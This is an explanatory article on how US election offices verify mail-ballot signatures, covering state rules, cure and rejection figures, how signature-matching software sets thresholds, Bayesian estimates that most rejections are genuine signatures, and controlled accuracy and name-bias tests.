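# Automated signature matching and ballot adjudication in elections

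## How mail ballots are checked and counted

Automatic signature verification (ASV) software compares the signature on a mail ballot envelope with signatures already in the voter's record. It produces either a score or one of two results: accept the envelope, or refer it to a person. In ballot adjudication, people decide how to count a ballot that a scanner could not read clearly. A mail ballot in the United States may go through both processes before its votes are counted.

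American mail voting grew from 33.1 million ballots in 2016 to 69.3 million in the pandemic election of 2020, then fell to 46.8 million in 2024, or 30.3 percent of turnout. These figures come from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025), which covers every state, the District of Columbia and five territories. State law governs most mail voting procedure, and practice differs between states and sometimes between neighbouring counties. The Trump administration tried to impose new federal rules on mail voting before the November 2026 midterms, but the Supreme Court blocked them, so mail voting could go ahead as before (Amenabar, *What to know about mail-in voting for the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

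Election staff make two separate decisions about each mail ballot. They first decide whether the envelope came from the voter named on it, without seeing the votes. They then decide what the marks on the ballot mean, without knowing the voter's name.

### The voter's part

In 2024 twelve states held all-mail elections, nine of them statewide, and automatically sent a ballot to every registered or active voter. In 25 states and territories a voter could join a permanent mail-ballot list, and elsewhere voters had to request a ballot for each election. The voter marks the ballot, seals it in the return envelope (some states add an inner secrecy envelope) and signs a printed statement, in many states under penalty of perjury. The envelope goes back by mail, by hand or through a drop box. Drop boxes took 41.8 percent of returned mail ballots in the places that keep track, according to the U.S.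 Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026).

### What states check

Thirty-two states compare the signature on the envelope with one on file, according to the August 2025 count in *Table 14* (2025) from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Of the other eighteen, nine check that the voter has signed but not whether the handwriting matches, though some of these nine also require a number. Georgia compares the driver's licence or identity card number on the envelope with the registration record, and New Mexico does the same with the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number. Seven states require a witness, or accept a notary in place of one. Missouri and Oklahoma require a notary or a similar officer.

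Some states combine these checks. Arkansas asks for a witness and a copy of an identity document, and also compares signatures. In Minnesota, election judges compare signatures only when the identity number on the envelope differs from the one on the ballot application.

Published counts depend on what the compiler includes. The Movement Advancement Project's *Absentee/Mail Ballot Verification* (2026) lists 39 states and the District of Columbia because it also includes states that check other identifying information. The two lists also differ on some places. NCSL lists West Virginia as comparing signatures and the District of Columbia as not doing so, while the Movement Advancement Project lists the reverse.

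### Who compares the signatures

A comparison needs a reference signature, which is one already in the voter's record, often from the registration form. Some states add signatures from driver's licence renewals, registration updates, or the electronic pad used when the person voted at a polling place. Some offices can show a reviewer several of these signatures, while others can show only one.

*Behind the Scenes of Mail Voting* (2021), from the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project, found that most counties reviewed signatures in tiers in the 2020 elections. In many of them, a machine first scans the envelope and captures the signature. In Miami-Dade County, Florida, a monitor then displayed it beside at least one reference signature. A staff member or the software makes the first comparison. If the signatures match, the review usually ends, and staff open the envelope and count the ballot.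 If they do not match, the envelope goes to a second reviewer, who can still accept it. If the second reviewer also sees a mismatch, some offices reject the ballot and others send it to a supervisor. In Detroit, a supervisor below the city clerk could reject ballots. Other places reserved that decision for the registrar, who heads the election office, or for a canvassing board, which reviews the returns before they become official.

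Some state laws specify who reviews signatures at a given stage. In Colorado, when one election judge finds a mismatch, two more judges from different parties look at the signatures together, and the county writes to the voter only if both agree that the signatures do not match. Texas assigns the review to a signature verification committee, and New York assigns it to a central board of canvassers.

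The reviewers may be permanent or temporary staff, and their training varies widely. In 2020 a forensic specialist trained reviewers in Miami-Dade, who then had to pass a test. In Wakulla County, one of Florida's least populous, officials had no forensic training and simply looked for similarities.

In offices that use ASV, the software handles the first tier. It gives each pair of signatures a match score, a number for how similar they are, and passes the envelope if the score reaches a threshold. An executive at Parascript, which sells such software, put the number of users in 2020 at about 70 large counties. That estimate comes from a vendor and is now six years old, so it is only a rough guide to how widely ASV is used. A 2020 survey of 33 California counties found that nine used ASV. Washington law allows any system that the secretary of state has approved, and Nevada law lets clerks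 check signatures electronically or by hand.

None of the California counties rejected a signature based on the software's decision alone, and the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project found the same pattern more widely. In many counties with ASV, staff could open the envelope once the software found a match, but a person typically reviewed a mismatch. This review gives genuine signatures that the software rejects another check, but a person may never check a forged signature that the software accepts.

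### Challenge, cure and rejection

A challenge is the first finding that an envelope has a signature problem, before the voter has had a chance to fix it. Cure is the process by which the voter confirms a challenged signature or supplies a missing one so that the ballot counts. Rejection is the final decision not to count the ballot. Election offices use these terms inconsistently, and some call a mismatch a "challenge" only after the last reviewer has confirmed it.

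Washington state follows the usual sequence. *Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State* (2026), by Allard, Grumbach and colleagues, explains that a ballot there is "signature challenged" if the signature is missing or doesn't match. County staff send the voter a notice by first-class mail with a declaration to sign and return, according to the UW Elections Database, a University of Washington research project. Offices in other states also telephone or send email. If the voter doesn't respond by the deadline, the ballot is rejected.

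In Colorado that deadline falls eight days after Election Day. If the voter has not answered the letter by then, or has denied returning the ballot, the county clerk must also send copies of the two signatures to the district attorney for investigation.

Cure is not available everywhere. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission counted 43 states and territories that allowed it in some form in 2024. The Movement Advancement Project's *Signature Cure* counts only those where the law requires officials to offer it, and finds 32 states and the District of Columbia. Without cure, a ballot is rejected once officials find a mismatch. Texas, Tennessee, Arkansas, South Dakota and Mississippi worked that way in 2020, and a Texas voter's ballot could be rejected with no notice from the election office before Election Day.

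### Opening the envelope

Once the signature passes, staff open the envelope, take out the ballot and put it with the others. In the ordinary procedure, nothing on the ballot then identifies the voter. This protects the secrecy of the vote, but it also makes acceptance final. Treating someone else's signature as the voter's is called a false acceptance. If an investigator later proves that a neighbour signed one of the envelopes, officials can prosecute the neighbour, but they cannot withdraw the vote because they cannot tell which ballot came from that envelope.

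The opposite error, a false rejection, treats the voter's own signature as not matching. The envelope stays sealed, so the voter loses the vote and nobody learns whom it was for. California and Idaho law forbid officials to open an envelope that has failed the check, and Illinois officials reject it unopened. The Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project found that most states without a cure process left such envelopes sealed in 2020.

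Officials can also challenge a ballot instead of accepting or rejecting it, and they can still reverse that decision. The envelope stays sealed and can wait until the deadline for a second reviewer or the voter's reply, whereas opening it cannot be undone. How long it can wait depends partly on when the work begins. Some states let staff check envelopes before Election Day, while others make them wait until the polls have closed, which leaves less time to reach a voter whose signature has failed.

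### Reading the marks

The second decision starts with anonymous ballots. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, 86.4 percent of American election jurisdictions used scanners in 2024 and 21.0 percent counted by hand, with some doing both. A scanner classes each voting target as marked or unmarked, broadly by how dark it is. Ballot adjudication begins when a mark is ambiguous, meaning too faint, too small or too far out of place for the scanner to class it as a vote or as no vote. Because the ballots are anonymous, nobody can ask the voter what a half-filled oval meant. This stage therefore has no equivalent of cure, and adjudicators have only the paper, or an image of it, to go on.

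### How many ballots fail

These national totals for the 2024 general election come from the Election Assistance Commission's survey and exclude the separate system for military and overseas voters.

| Mail ballots, 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to voters | 66,867,671 | |
| Returned | 47,957,093 | 72.0% of those sent |
| Counted | 47,629,437 | 98.8% of those returned |
| Rejected | 584,463 | 1.2% of those returned |
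| Entered the cure process | 585,457 | 1.5% of those returned |
| Cured | 317,191 | 54.3% of those that entered |
| Rejected after entering the cure process | 270,753 | |

Counted and rejected ballots together exceed returned ballots by about 257,000, partly because Alabama, Connecticut and Mississippi did not report how many ballots were returned, and partly because the figures from a dozen other states and territories do not add up. The survey calculates each percentage using only the states that reported both the numerator and the denominator.

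The number of rejected ballots nearly equals the number that entered cure only by coincidence. Rejected ballots include those that arrived late, which voters cannot fix with a declaration, and exclude those that were cured. Twelve states, including Georgia, Pennsylvania and Oregon, could not report how many of their ballots entered cure, so the true number that did is higher. Success varied widely among the states that kept count, with voters curing 94.8 percent of such ballots in Maryland and 21.4 percent in the District of Columbia.

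Signature problems are the largest single cause of rejection. Non-matching or incomplete signatures accounted for 40.7 percent of rejected ballots, and missing signatures for another 10 percent. Late arrival accounted for 17.8 percent, and 11.1 percent came from people who had already cast a ballot that officials accepted. If the same share held nationally, non-matching or incomplete signatures would account for about 238,000 rejected ballots, or one in every 200 returned.

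That share is an imprecise measure of signature mismatches. It also counts incomplete signatures, which raises it, while the way some states categorize rejections lowers it. Oregon filed 96.1 percent of its rejections, nearly 37,000 ballots, under "other", and states' explanations of that category include "All signature issues". In Washington, where the records separate the causes, missing signatures, mismatches and lateness together account for over 95 percent of rejections, according to the UW Elections Database's *Vote-by-Mail Ballot Rejections in Washington State* (2026).

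MIT Election Lab's *Administration of Mail-In Voting* puts mail ballot rejections at 0.34 percent of all votes cast in 2024, in person and by mail, the same share as in 2020. But the national average is a poor guide to the rate in any one place or group of voters. Ballotpedia (2025) reported rejection rates of 0.2 percent in Vermont, Maine and Indiana, 0.9 percent in Arizona and 3.1 percent in Michigan. Maine and Indiana compare signatures and have the same reported rate as Vermont, which does not, so a state can compare signatures and still reject very few ballots.

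All of these figures describe the first decision, and none of the survey's reasons for rejection concerns the marks on the ballot. If a scanner misses a faint mark in the race for governor and nobody looks at it again, the voter loses that vote, but the ballot is still among the 47.6 million listed as counted.

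## How signature-matching software works and why its errors are lopsided

ASV software measures how similar two signature images are. The election office treats enough similarity as evidence that the same person wrote both, but the software cannot directly determine whether the voter named on the envelope signed it. The San Bernardino County Registrar of Voters in California accordingly describes the result as a confidence rating, not a ruling that the signature is valid or invalid.

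### From envelope to match score

Staff feed the returned envelopes through a machine that scans the outside of each one. Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, has two Agilis machines that can each process about 18,000 signatures an hour, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How many mail ballots make it through the signature verification machine?* The software then locates the signature, usually by cropping the image to the area where the envelope's design puts the signature line. A mistake at this step affects every later step. If the voter wrote past the edge of the box, the crop may cut off the end of the surname. If the crop includes part of a handwritten date, the software may compare the date as part of the signature.

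The software then cleans the image by removing specks and printed lines, straightening the signature and scaling it to a standard size. Some systems work from a binary image, in which every point is either black or white. Maricopa County's election plan, as quoted by the Arizona Attorney General (2022), describes such a scan by Runbeck, the county's election contractor. A binary image makes strokes easy to trace, but it loses the shading that can show where the pen pressed harder.

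The software then reduces each signature to measurements it can compare. Parascript's *How Automated Signature Verification Supports Efficient, Reliable Vote-by-Mail Programs*, a vendor's white paper from 2020, describes four methods that the company's SignatureXpert product combines. One breaks handwriting into 64 basic pen motions and lines up the sequence in one signature with the sequence in the other. Another picks out distinctive points, joins them into triangles and compares the triangles. A third compares short fragments of the two signatures, and the fourth uses a neural network to compare more than 30 characteristics of the whole image, such as slant, curves and the ratio of width to height.

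In much recent research, a neural network learns its own measurements instead. It turns an image x into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called an embedding and written f(x). The difference between an envelope signature x and a reference signature r is the distance between their embeddings, d = ‖f(x) − f(r)‖, and the match score falls as d rises. Developers train the network on many pairs of signatures, adjusting it so that the two embeddings are close together if the same person wrote both signatures and far apart if different people did. The trained network can compare signatures by people whose handwriting was not in the training data. Election offices need this because they have too few signatures from each voter to train a separate model for each.

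If the office has several reference signatures, the software can use the best score, the average score, or the distance to an average embedding. Using the best score helps a voter who signs in two different styles, but it also gives an impostor more chances to score close to a reference, so a threshold that suits one reference may be too lenient for five. In Clark County, the machine uses only the voter's last signature on record, while the bipartisan team that later reviews doubtful envelopes looks at all the voter's signatures on record.

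The last step is to compare the score with the county's threshold. In Washoe County, Nevada, staff review the signatures that score below the threshold, and the county contacts the voter only if at least two employees find a reasonable question about the signature, according to the Washoe County Registrar of Voters' *Automatic Signature Verification*.

Scores from different systems have no common scale. Runbeck, which makes the Agilis machine, recommends starting at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in a piece critical of signature checks. Under a 2022 Maricopa County contract for Verus Pro, another Runbeck product, signatures that scored 10 or higher went into a "high-confidence" queue, Mittelstadt (2023) reported. The counties also used the scores differently. Clark County counted a ballot without further signature review if the machine found a match, whereas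 Maricopa officials told the Arizona Daily Star that a person reviewed every ballot in both queues.

### What the images leave out

A signing tablet can record the pen's position many times a second, and sometimes its pressure. Software can use this data to work out the order and speed of the strokes and any pauses. Researchers call checking signatures this way "online verification", and they continue to work on it in papers such as *Online Handwritten Signature Verification Based on Temporal-Spatial Graph Attention Transformer* (2025). A forger who has copied the shape of a signature still has to reproduce the movement, which is harder to see and to practise.

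Reviewers see only the finished signature on the envelope and try to infer how the pen moved, but quite different movements can leave the same line. Ballotpedia's *How do election workers match signatures?* (2024) lists halting strokes and visible pen lifts among the signs of copying. But a voter who has a tremor, or who signed against a car door, may also produce a halting line.

References from electronic signature pads have further problems. An office that keeps only a picture of the signature loses the record of how the stylus moved, and a stylus on a slippery surface produces a different shape from a pen on paper. At a June 2020 meeting of Ohio's Board of Voting Machine Examiners, a speaker said that a pad signature "is going to vary somewhat" from one in ink. Resolution can also be poor. The plaintiffs in *Stokke v. Cegavske* (2020) alleged that the maker of Agilis required scans of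 at least 200 dots per inch, and that Clark County used driver's licence signatures below that. Parascript (2020) announced a version of its software that uses machine learning to improve licence images before comparing them. Such software can sharpen edges, but it can only guess at small strokes the pad never recorded.

The age of the reference signature also matters. The League of Women Voters of Ohio's *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020) pointed out that years or decades may separate a voter's registration form from the ballot. Ohio law required officials to compare the envelope with the signature on that form. Franklin County typically did so, while Stark County used a more recent signature when it had one. In Mother Jones' *Questionable Signature Matching Could Disqualify Thousands of Nevada Voters* (2024), experts said that states often lack enough samples for a reliable comparison.

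Envelope design affects the signature a voter writes on the envelope. Parascript lists available space, along with health, age and emotional state, among the things that change how people sign. A voter with a long name may squeeze or drop letters to fit a short box, and scaling the image afterwards restores its size but not its proportions.

Differences like these still mislead current models. *Self-Supervised Diffusion Models for Handwritten Signature Verification via Ruin Reconstruction* (2026) includes examples of errors by a neural model called SigDiffuser. Some of the genuine signatures it rejected were shorter than the reference and leaned more. In a set of Chinese signatures, one writer had joined the strokes in the reference but written them stiffly and separately in the rejected sample. The forgeries it accepted usually resembled the reference in one respect, such as the slant or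 the middle part of the name. The rejected signatures are more worrying for an election office, because a voter signing in a hurry or with a stiff hand could easily produce similar ones.

### What vendors disclose

Parascript publishes a fair amount about its general methods. It says it trained the software on hundreds of thousands of genuine and fraudulent signatures, that a comparison takes less than a second, and that the results are more reliable than those of well-trained staff. The white paper gives no error rates to support the last claim, and it doesn't specify whose signatures the company used for training or how much weight each of the four methods carries. *SignatureXpert.AI*, Parascript's product page for the newer version, cites a study in a Colorado county that confirmed the software's accuracy, but it also gives no figures.

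A vendor's commercial interests and the risk of helping forgers are reasons to keep its exact methods secret, but not its error rates. A registrar who tries several thresholds can see how many envelopes pass at each one, but not how many of those carry someone else's signature. Measuring that requires a test on signatures whose authorship is known.

Counties do not always publicise how they use the software. Maricopa's scoring rule came out through a public records request. The Arizona Attorney General's office, which was in dispute with the county, complained that Maricopa had added Verus Pro to its process in June 2020 without public discussion or approval from the secretary of state.

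Parascript also calls its results tamper-proof, arguing that nobody can pressure software into discarding one candidate's ballots. This is an advantage over a partisan reviewer, since the software processes only the envelope. But someone still chooses the threshold, and changing it affects thousands of envelopes at once.

### Two error rates and one threshold

The false rejection rate is the share of voters' own signatures that the software rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of other people's signatures that it accepts. Neither rate shows what share of the rejected signatures were written by someone else, because neither is calculated as a share of rejections.

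Genuine signatures tend to score higher than false ones, but a careless genuine signature can score below a careful copy. No threshold can therefore separate the two groups completely. Raising it rejects more false signatures but also more genuine ones, and lowering it accepts more of both. The figures below are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Genuine signatures that score too low | False signatures that score high enough |
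|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 20% |
| 50 | 20% | 10% |
| 60 | 35% | 4% |

Better software or better reference signatures can reduce both errors, which changing the threshold cannot do. How low the two rates can go in real election offices is disputed. In *State's Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023), the State of Colorado told a court that the two sides' experts "flatly disagree" about whether the state's procedure can be reliable.

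In lawsuits over Clark County's 2020 process, Republicans argued that the county had set the threshold on its Agilis machine too leniently and that the machine should have accepted even fewer than the roughly 30 percent of signatures it did. Officials testified that the machine had tested well at that setting, and the lawsuits failed, according to Gigafact's *Did Clark County, Nevada use a defective signature-matching computer system*.

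The false acceptance rate also depends on who signed. Even a lenient system should notice when a husband and wife sign their own names on each other's ballot envelopes. A daughter who imitates her father's signature after years of watching him sign cheques is much harder to catch. A vendor could therefore report a very low rate by testing mostly with signatures of other names, so the rate means little without a description of the false signatures used in the test.

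In most offices the software only refers the signatures it rejects to staff, and later steps clear most of the genuine ones. At the threshold of 50 in the invented table, the software refers 20 percent of genuine signatures and 90 percent of false ones. If staff find a mismatch in 5 percent of the genuine signatures referred, and half of the affected voters fail to cure, the whole process rejects 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5 percent of genuine signatures. If staff reject nine-tenths of the false signatures referred, and nobody cures them, the process stops 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of false signatures. Adding a reviewer who can only accept signatures lowers both percentages, because that reviewer saves some genuine votes and lets through some false ones.

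### Why rarity matters

Very few people sign someone else's envelope, so even a low error rate can mean that most rejected signatures are genuine. In a hypothetical election with 1,000,000 envelopes, 100 were not signed by the voter. The whole process, including staff review and cure, wrongly rejects 0.5 percent of genuine signatures and catches 80 percent of false ones. It therefore rejects about 5,000 genuine signatures and 80 false ones.

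| | Signed by the voter | Signed by someone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | about 994,900 | 20 | 994,920 |
| Rejected | about 5,000 | 80 | 5,080 |
| Total | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The process gives the correct result for 99.5 percent of all envelopes and catches four out of five false signatures, but about 98 percent of its rejections are errors. This happens because even a small share of the 999,900 genuine signatures is far more than most of the 100 false ones.

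Write p for the share of envelopes that someone else signed, f for the share of genuine signatures that the process rejects, and d for the share of false ones that it catches. Then:

share of rejections that are genuine = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

The share of rejections that are errors depends on all three numbers, but only a large change would bring it near half. With ten times as many false signatures, 1,000 in a million, 86 percent of rejections would still be errors. Cutting the wrongful rejection rate from 0.5 to 0.05 percent would have nearly the same effect. False signatures would have to reach about 6,200 in a million before half of the rejections were correct.

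The 0.5 percent is a realistic order of magnitude, since offices rejected about one in 200 returned mail ballots in 2024 for non-matching or incomplete signatures. The 100 false signatures and the 80 percent are assumptions, because no office has a complete record of the false signatures it received.

Because false signatures are rare, a stricter software threshold also means referring many more genuine signatures for each additional false one caught. If the office in the invented table raised its threshold from 50 to 60, it would refer about 150,000 more genuine signatures per million and catch six more false ones. A low match score is weak evidence of forgery, because when 9,999 of every 10,000 envelopes are genuine, most envelopes with low scores are likely to be genuine too.

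### Street's estimates

Alexander Street, a political scientist at Carroll College in Montana, applied this reasoning to Ohio in an August 2020 expert report for the League of Women Voters of Ohio's lawsuit. Dwyer and Schlosberg (2020) reported his main result in *Signature verification could complicate massive mail ballot count, experts say* as a 97 percent likelihood that a ballot rejected for a mismatch should have counted.

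Street used Bayes' theorem, which gives the formula above. He took the error rates from a 2001 experiment by Kam and colleagues, in which professional document examiners wrongly rejected 7.05 percent of genuine signatures and caught 99.51 percent of false ones. He chose these figures as a best case because he doubted that election staff, who had less training and less time, could do as well.

The share of false signatures was harder to find. There is no comprehensive record of how often people sign the wrong envelope, so Street assumed that it happens about as often as they forget to sign, which was roughly 0.2 percent of mail ballots in 2016 and 2018. He added 0.025 percent for fraud, the highest academic estimate he knew for any kind of voter fraud. That figure was an upper estimate of double voting in 2012, which signature checks would not prevent. If 0.225 percent of signatures are false,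 the formula implies that 97 percent of rejections are wrong.

This means about 31 wrongful rejections for each correct one. Street gave the figure as 32 because he also counted the correct rejection. His table of alternative assumptions repeats the error throughout, and the version here corrects it.

| Share of envelopes with a false signature | Wrongful rejections per correct one, expert accuracy | Wrongful rejections per correct one, lay accuracy |
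|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40,000 | 2,834 | 11,162 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 708 | 2,790 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 283 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 400 | 28 | 111 |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 28 |

Even in the bottom row, which Street considered utterly implausible, about 88 percent of experts' rejections would be wrong. So the number of false signatures could be many times higher than he assumed and his conclusion would still hold.

The error rates are the weaker part of the estimate. Together, Street's inputs imply that staff would reject about 7.3 percent of all envelopes. Washington officials challenged only 1.6 percent of ballots between 2020 and 2024, before any were cured, according to the University of Washington (2026). In Ohio itself, about 1.2 million people voted by mail in the 2016 general election. Street's inputs would give about 87,000 rejections for that election, but the League's motion cites 324 for mismatched signatures.

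Election staff are evidently far more lenient than the examiners in the experiment, and lenient staff accept more false signatures as well as more genuine ones. If 0.225 percent of Ohio's envelopes had a false signature, there were about 2,700 of them in 2016. Even if all 324 rejections were correct, staff caught no more than 12 percent of the false signatures. Either false signatures are much rarer than Street assumed, which would raise the genuine share, or staff accept most of them, in which case his 99.51 percent is far too high.

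Actual rejections allow a rough check that doesn't rely on experimental error rates. *Signature Verification* (2020) puts mismatch rejections in the 2018 midterms at about 64,000, out of some 30 million returned mail ballots. If one ballot in 4,000 was fraudulent and officials caught them all, fraud would explain 7,500 rejections, and the other 88 percent would be genuine signatures or honest mistakes. But if officials also rejected about 30,000 wrong-envelope signatures, half the number Street assumed, the share of genuine signatures would drop to about 41 percent. That share therefore depends heavily on how often people in the same household sign each other's envelopes, which nobody has counted. Some offices don't reject these ballots at all. In Street's own county in Montana, officials accept swapped signatures if they have both spouses' ballots.

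A 2024 article by Street gave a lower estimate, that more than 80 percent of rejected signatures are genuine, according to *Bureaucratic Bias or Voter-Side Factors* by Herndon, Oskooii and Rios. They calculate that this rate would mean over 100,000 ballots were wrongly rejected in Washington between 2019 and 2024. Their calculation applies Street's estimate to one state and does not independently confirm it.

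The two figures are compatible, since 97 percent is also more than 80. If the later estimate really is lower, a more realistic error rate could explain the difference. Street's 2020 formula gives 80 percent if the wrongful rejection rate is 0.9 percent instead of 7.05 percent and everything else stays the same. With the rate still at 7.05 percent, it also gives 80 percent if one signature in 57 is false, but that is much harder to believe. These calculations don't establish which inputs Street changed.

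Cure records offer more direct evidence, though only about challenges. Voters cured just over half of the ballots that entered the cure process in 2024. When a voter confirms a challenged signature, the office's first finding was probably wrong. No response is harder to interpret, because the voter may have moved, missed the letter or decided not to bother. Curing also keeps some genuine signatures from being rejected, so they should make up a smaller share of final rejections than of challenges.

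### Whether checking deters fraud

In InvestigateWest's *Why does Washington state reject tens of thousands of ballots?*, an elections lawyer named Hamilton said that the little fraud caught by signature checks did not justify losing the votes of tens of thousands of people. That judgment, like the calculations above, assumes that the number of false signatures would be the same without checks. Defenders of checking can reply that the number is low because people expect a check. Someone who would otherwise fill in a neighbour's ballot may decide against it, and the rejection figures would not show that.

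In the worked example, the process loses 5,000 genuine votes and stops 80 false ones per million ballots. To protect as many votes as it loses, it would also have to deter about 4,900 false votes per million ballots, 49 times the 100 that people still attempt.

Counting votes this way understates the danger fraud poses to the result of a close race. If the 5,000 voters who lost their ballots favoured one candidate by 52 percent to 48, rejecting their ballots would change the margin by 200 votes. Casting 200 fraudulent ballots for the same candidate would change it just as much. Someone who cares most about the correct winner may therefore accept more wrongful rejections than someone who cares most about each voter's right to take part, though neither would want rejections to fall mainly on one side's supporters.

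Street acknowledged that signature checks might deter fraud if people knew about them, but he knew of no survey showing whether people did. Known cases of fraud are very rare. Street cited one academic estimate of about one case in 1.7 million absentee ballots, and he found 206 cases of fraudulent use of absentee ballots in the Heritage Foundation's database for 1979 to 2020. These numbers cannot settle whether checks deter fraud, because many of the elections they cover had signature checks and they leave out undiscovered fraud.

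Fraud records from states that do not compare signatures are weak evidence about whether comparison deters fraud. An office that never compares signatures is less likely to discover a false one, so its records could show little fraud whether or not much occurred. These states also have other safeguards. A false statement on the envelope carries a legal penalty whether or not anyone compares the handwriting, and All Voting is Local's *Signed, Sealed, Delivered—Then Discarded* treats that penalty as a separate layer of security. After Pennsylvania's highest court barred rejections for mismatch in 2020, a county election board member there pointed to the felony penalty and to the identification that voters must give when they apply for a ballot.

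A penalty deters only people who think they might get caught, but even without signature comparison, the victim may notice the fraud. In *Stokke v. Cegavske*, a Nevada voter alleged that officials turned her away because they had already accepted a mail ballot in her name, which she said she had not signed.

A Colorado case shows both the use and the limits of the state's safeguards. Police arrested a mail carrier and another resident on suspicion of stealing and submitting other people's ballots. Officials removed at least nine of the ballots for suspected fraud but counted at least three others, TheBlaze reported. If the allegations are true, signature checks and the prospect of felony charges did not deter the two suspects, though one case cannot show how many other people were deterred.

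If a signature check deters fraud simply by existing, a lenient check could provide most of the deterrence while rejecting few genuine ballots. The Kansas Secretary of State, defending the state's signature law in *Secretary's memorandum in support of motion for summary judgment* (2025), stressed that Kansas rejected only 130 advance mail ballots for mismatch in the 2022 general election. No study cited in these disputes measures whether strict checks deter more people than lenient ones. Street argued that the trade-off would be more reasonable if voters received prompt notice of a mismatch and a convenient way to cure it. Allowing voters to cure mismatches reduces the number of genuine votes lost, and an impostor would still have to pass the signature comparison.

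## Controlled tests of people and software comparing signatures

To measure errors directly, researchers give people or software signatures whose authors they already know, and count the wrong answers.

### Document examiners and laypeople

In the 2001 experiment behind Street's estimates, Kam and colleagues had professional document examiners and laypeople each compare six signatures by one person with six others. Participants did not know how many of the second six were genuine.

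| | Genuine signatures rejected | False signatures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Document examiners | 7.05% | 0.49% |
| Laypeople | 26.1% | 6.47% |

Laypeople did worse on both counts, though both groups rejected a far larger share of genuine signatures than election staff do.

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) reports what was then the largest test of practising examiners. The test used handwriting samples, typically half a page long, and no signatures. The researchers assigned each of 86 examiners 100 comparisons over about ten months. The same person had written both samples in 44 of the comparisons, and different people had written them in the other 56. For the pairs by different people, the researchers chose writers whose handwriting looked alike and left out pairs that the examiners on their own team considered easy.

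The examiners chose one of five conclusions for each comparison.

| Examiner's conclusion | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written by the known writer | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written by the known writer | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written by the known writer | 1.1% | 29.6% |

The study's main error rates are 3.1 percent for wrongly matching different writers and 1.1 percent for wrongly attributing one writer's samples to different writers. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that this calculation in effect treats "no conclusion" as a correct answer. Leaving those responses out raises the rate of wrong matches to 3.6 percent. Kukucka also objected to counting only definite conclusions as errors. If "probably written" counts too, the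 rate is about 9 percent. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that examiners use "probably" deliberately, to convey weaker evidence, and that the original study had also reported the rate without inconclusive answers.

An election reviewer has less choice, because the office must eventually either count the ballot or not. If the examiners had treated "no conclusion" as a match, they would have rejected 3.2 percent of the same-writer samples and accepted 22.6 percent of the different-writer samples. If they had treated it as a mismatch, they would have rejected 11.7 percent and accepted 7.9 percent. An instruction about doubtful cases therefore trades one kind of error for the other, much as a software threshold does. It could matter even more for signatures, which contain far less writing than half a page and may leave a reviewer in doubt more often.

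Training mainly made examiners more cautious. The 63 examiners with at least two years of formal, supervised training gave a definite conclusion in 35 percent of comparisons, while the other 23 did so in 60 percent. The less trained group gave more correct definite answers but also more wrong ones. When its members concluded that the known writer had written a sample, they were correct 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 95.2 percent for the better trained group. Hicklin and colleagues compared this with a 1997 study by Kam and colleagues in which laypeople "overmatched", finding many of the true matches but also many false ones. In the 2001 signature test, laypeople's more common error was to reject genuine signatures, so a lack of training does not always lead to the same kind of error.

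Examiners' accuracy was not associated with their years of experience. Eight examiners made 61 of the 114 definite false matches, so an office that checks each reviewer's decisions might find that a few people make many of the errors.

Asking reviewers to refer only the cases they find difficult for further review would miss many errors. The examiners rated most of their definite false matches as easy or very easy comparisons. In the worst case, 23 responses wrongly attributed one twin's handwriting to the other, and 19 of those came with a rating of easy or very easy. Overall, the false match rate was 8.7 percent for twins and 2.5 percent for other pairs of writers.

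Between 31 and 48 examiners judged each sample. A majority never reached a wrong conclusion, though for many samples no conclusion had a majority. Voting protects much less against error in an election office with two or three reviewers, especially if the second reviewer can see the first one's decision.

### Genuine signatures under Hispanic and White names

Herndon and colleagues tested whether the name on an envelope affects how people judge the signature. They had found that Washington officials rejected a larger share of ballots from voters with Hispanic surnames and wanted to know whether the reviewers were responsible.

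In October and November 2022, 1,797 Washington residents recruited through online survey panels took part in the experiment. Each imagined being an election worker and accepted or rejected 24 pairs of signatures, shown in random order in three sets of eight. Each pair had one signature in ink and one written on a phone touchscreen, to imitate the signature pads in driver's licence offices. A printed name appeared above each pair. Nine names, such as Araceli Pacheco and Jorge Contreras, suggested a Hispanic voter, and fifteen, such as Luke Koch and Penny Cox, suggested a White one.

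The researchers recruited 24 volunteers of various ethnic backgrounds in the Los Angeles area and randomly assigned them the names, so a White volunteer could sign as Jorge Contreras and a Hispanic volunteer as Luke Koch. All the pairs were genuine, because the same volunteer had written both signatures.

Participants accepted 55.0 percent of the signatures under Hispanic names and 60.5 percent of those under White names, a gap of 5.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 4.6 to 6.3). When the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Washington's voting-age citizens, the rates were 56.1 and 60.2 percent, a gap of 4.1 points (interval, 2.5 to 5.6).

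Overall, participants rejected about 42 percent of the genuine signatures. Herndon and colleagues attribute the difference from real elections to the setting. Election workers start by presuming that signatures are valid, and a canvassing board can overturn their decisions. The participants were not told to presume validity, and they decided alone. The signatures may also have been unusually hard to match, because the volunteers signed invented names they had not practised, once with a pen and once on a phone.

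The test included no forgeries, so a participant who accepted every pair would have scored perfectly. The results measure only false rejections and cannot show whether stricter participants would have caught more forgeries.

Herndon and colleagues defend using untrained participants by pointing out that Washington did not require training for its signature reviewers until a 2023 legal settlement, which applied to some counties. That makes the participants' inexperience less of a problem, but each survey respondent saw 24 signatures, whereas an election worker may see thousands.

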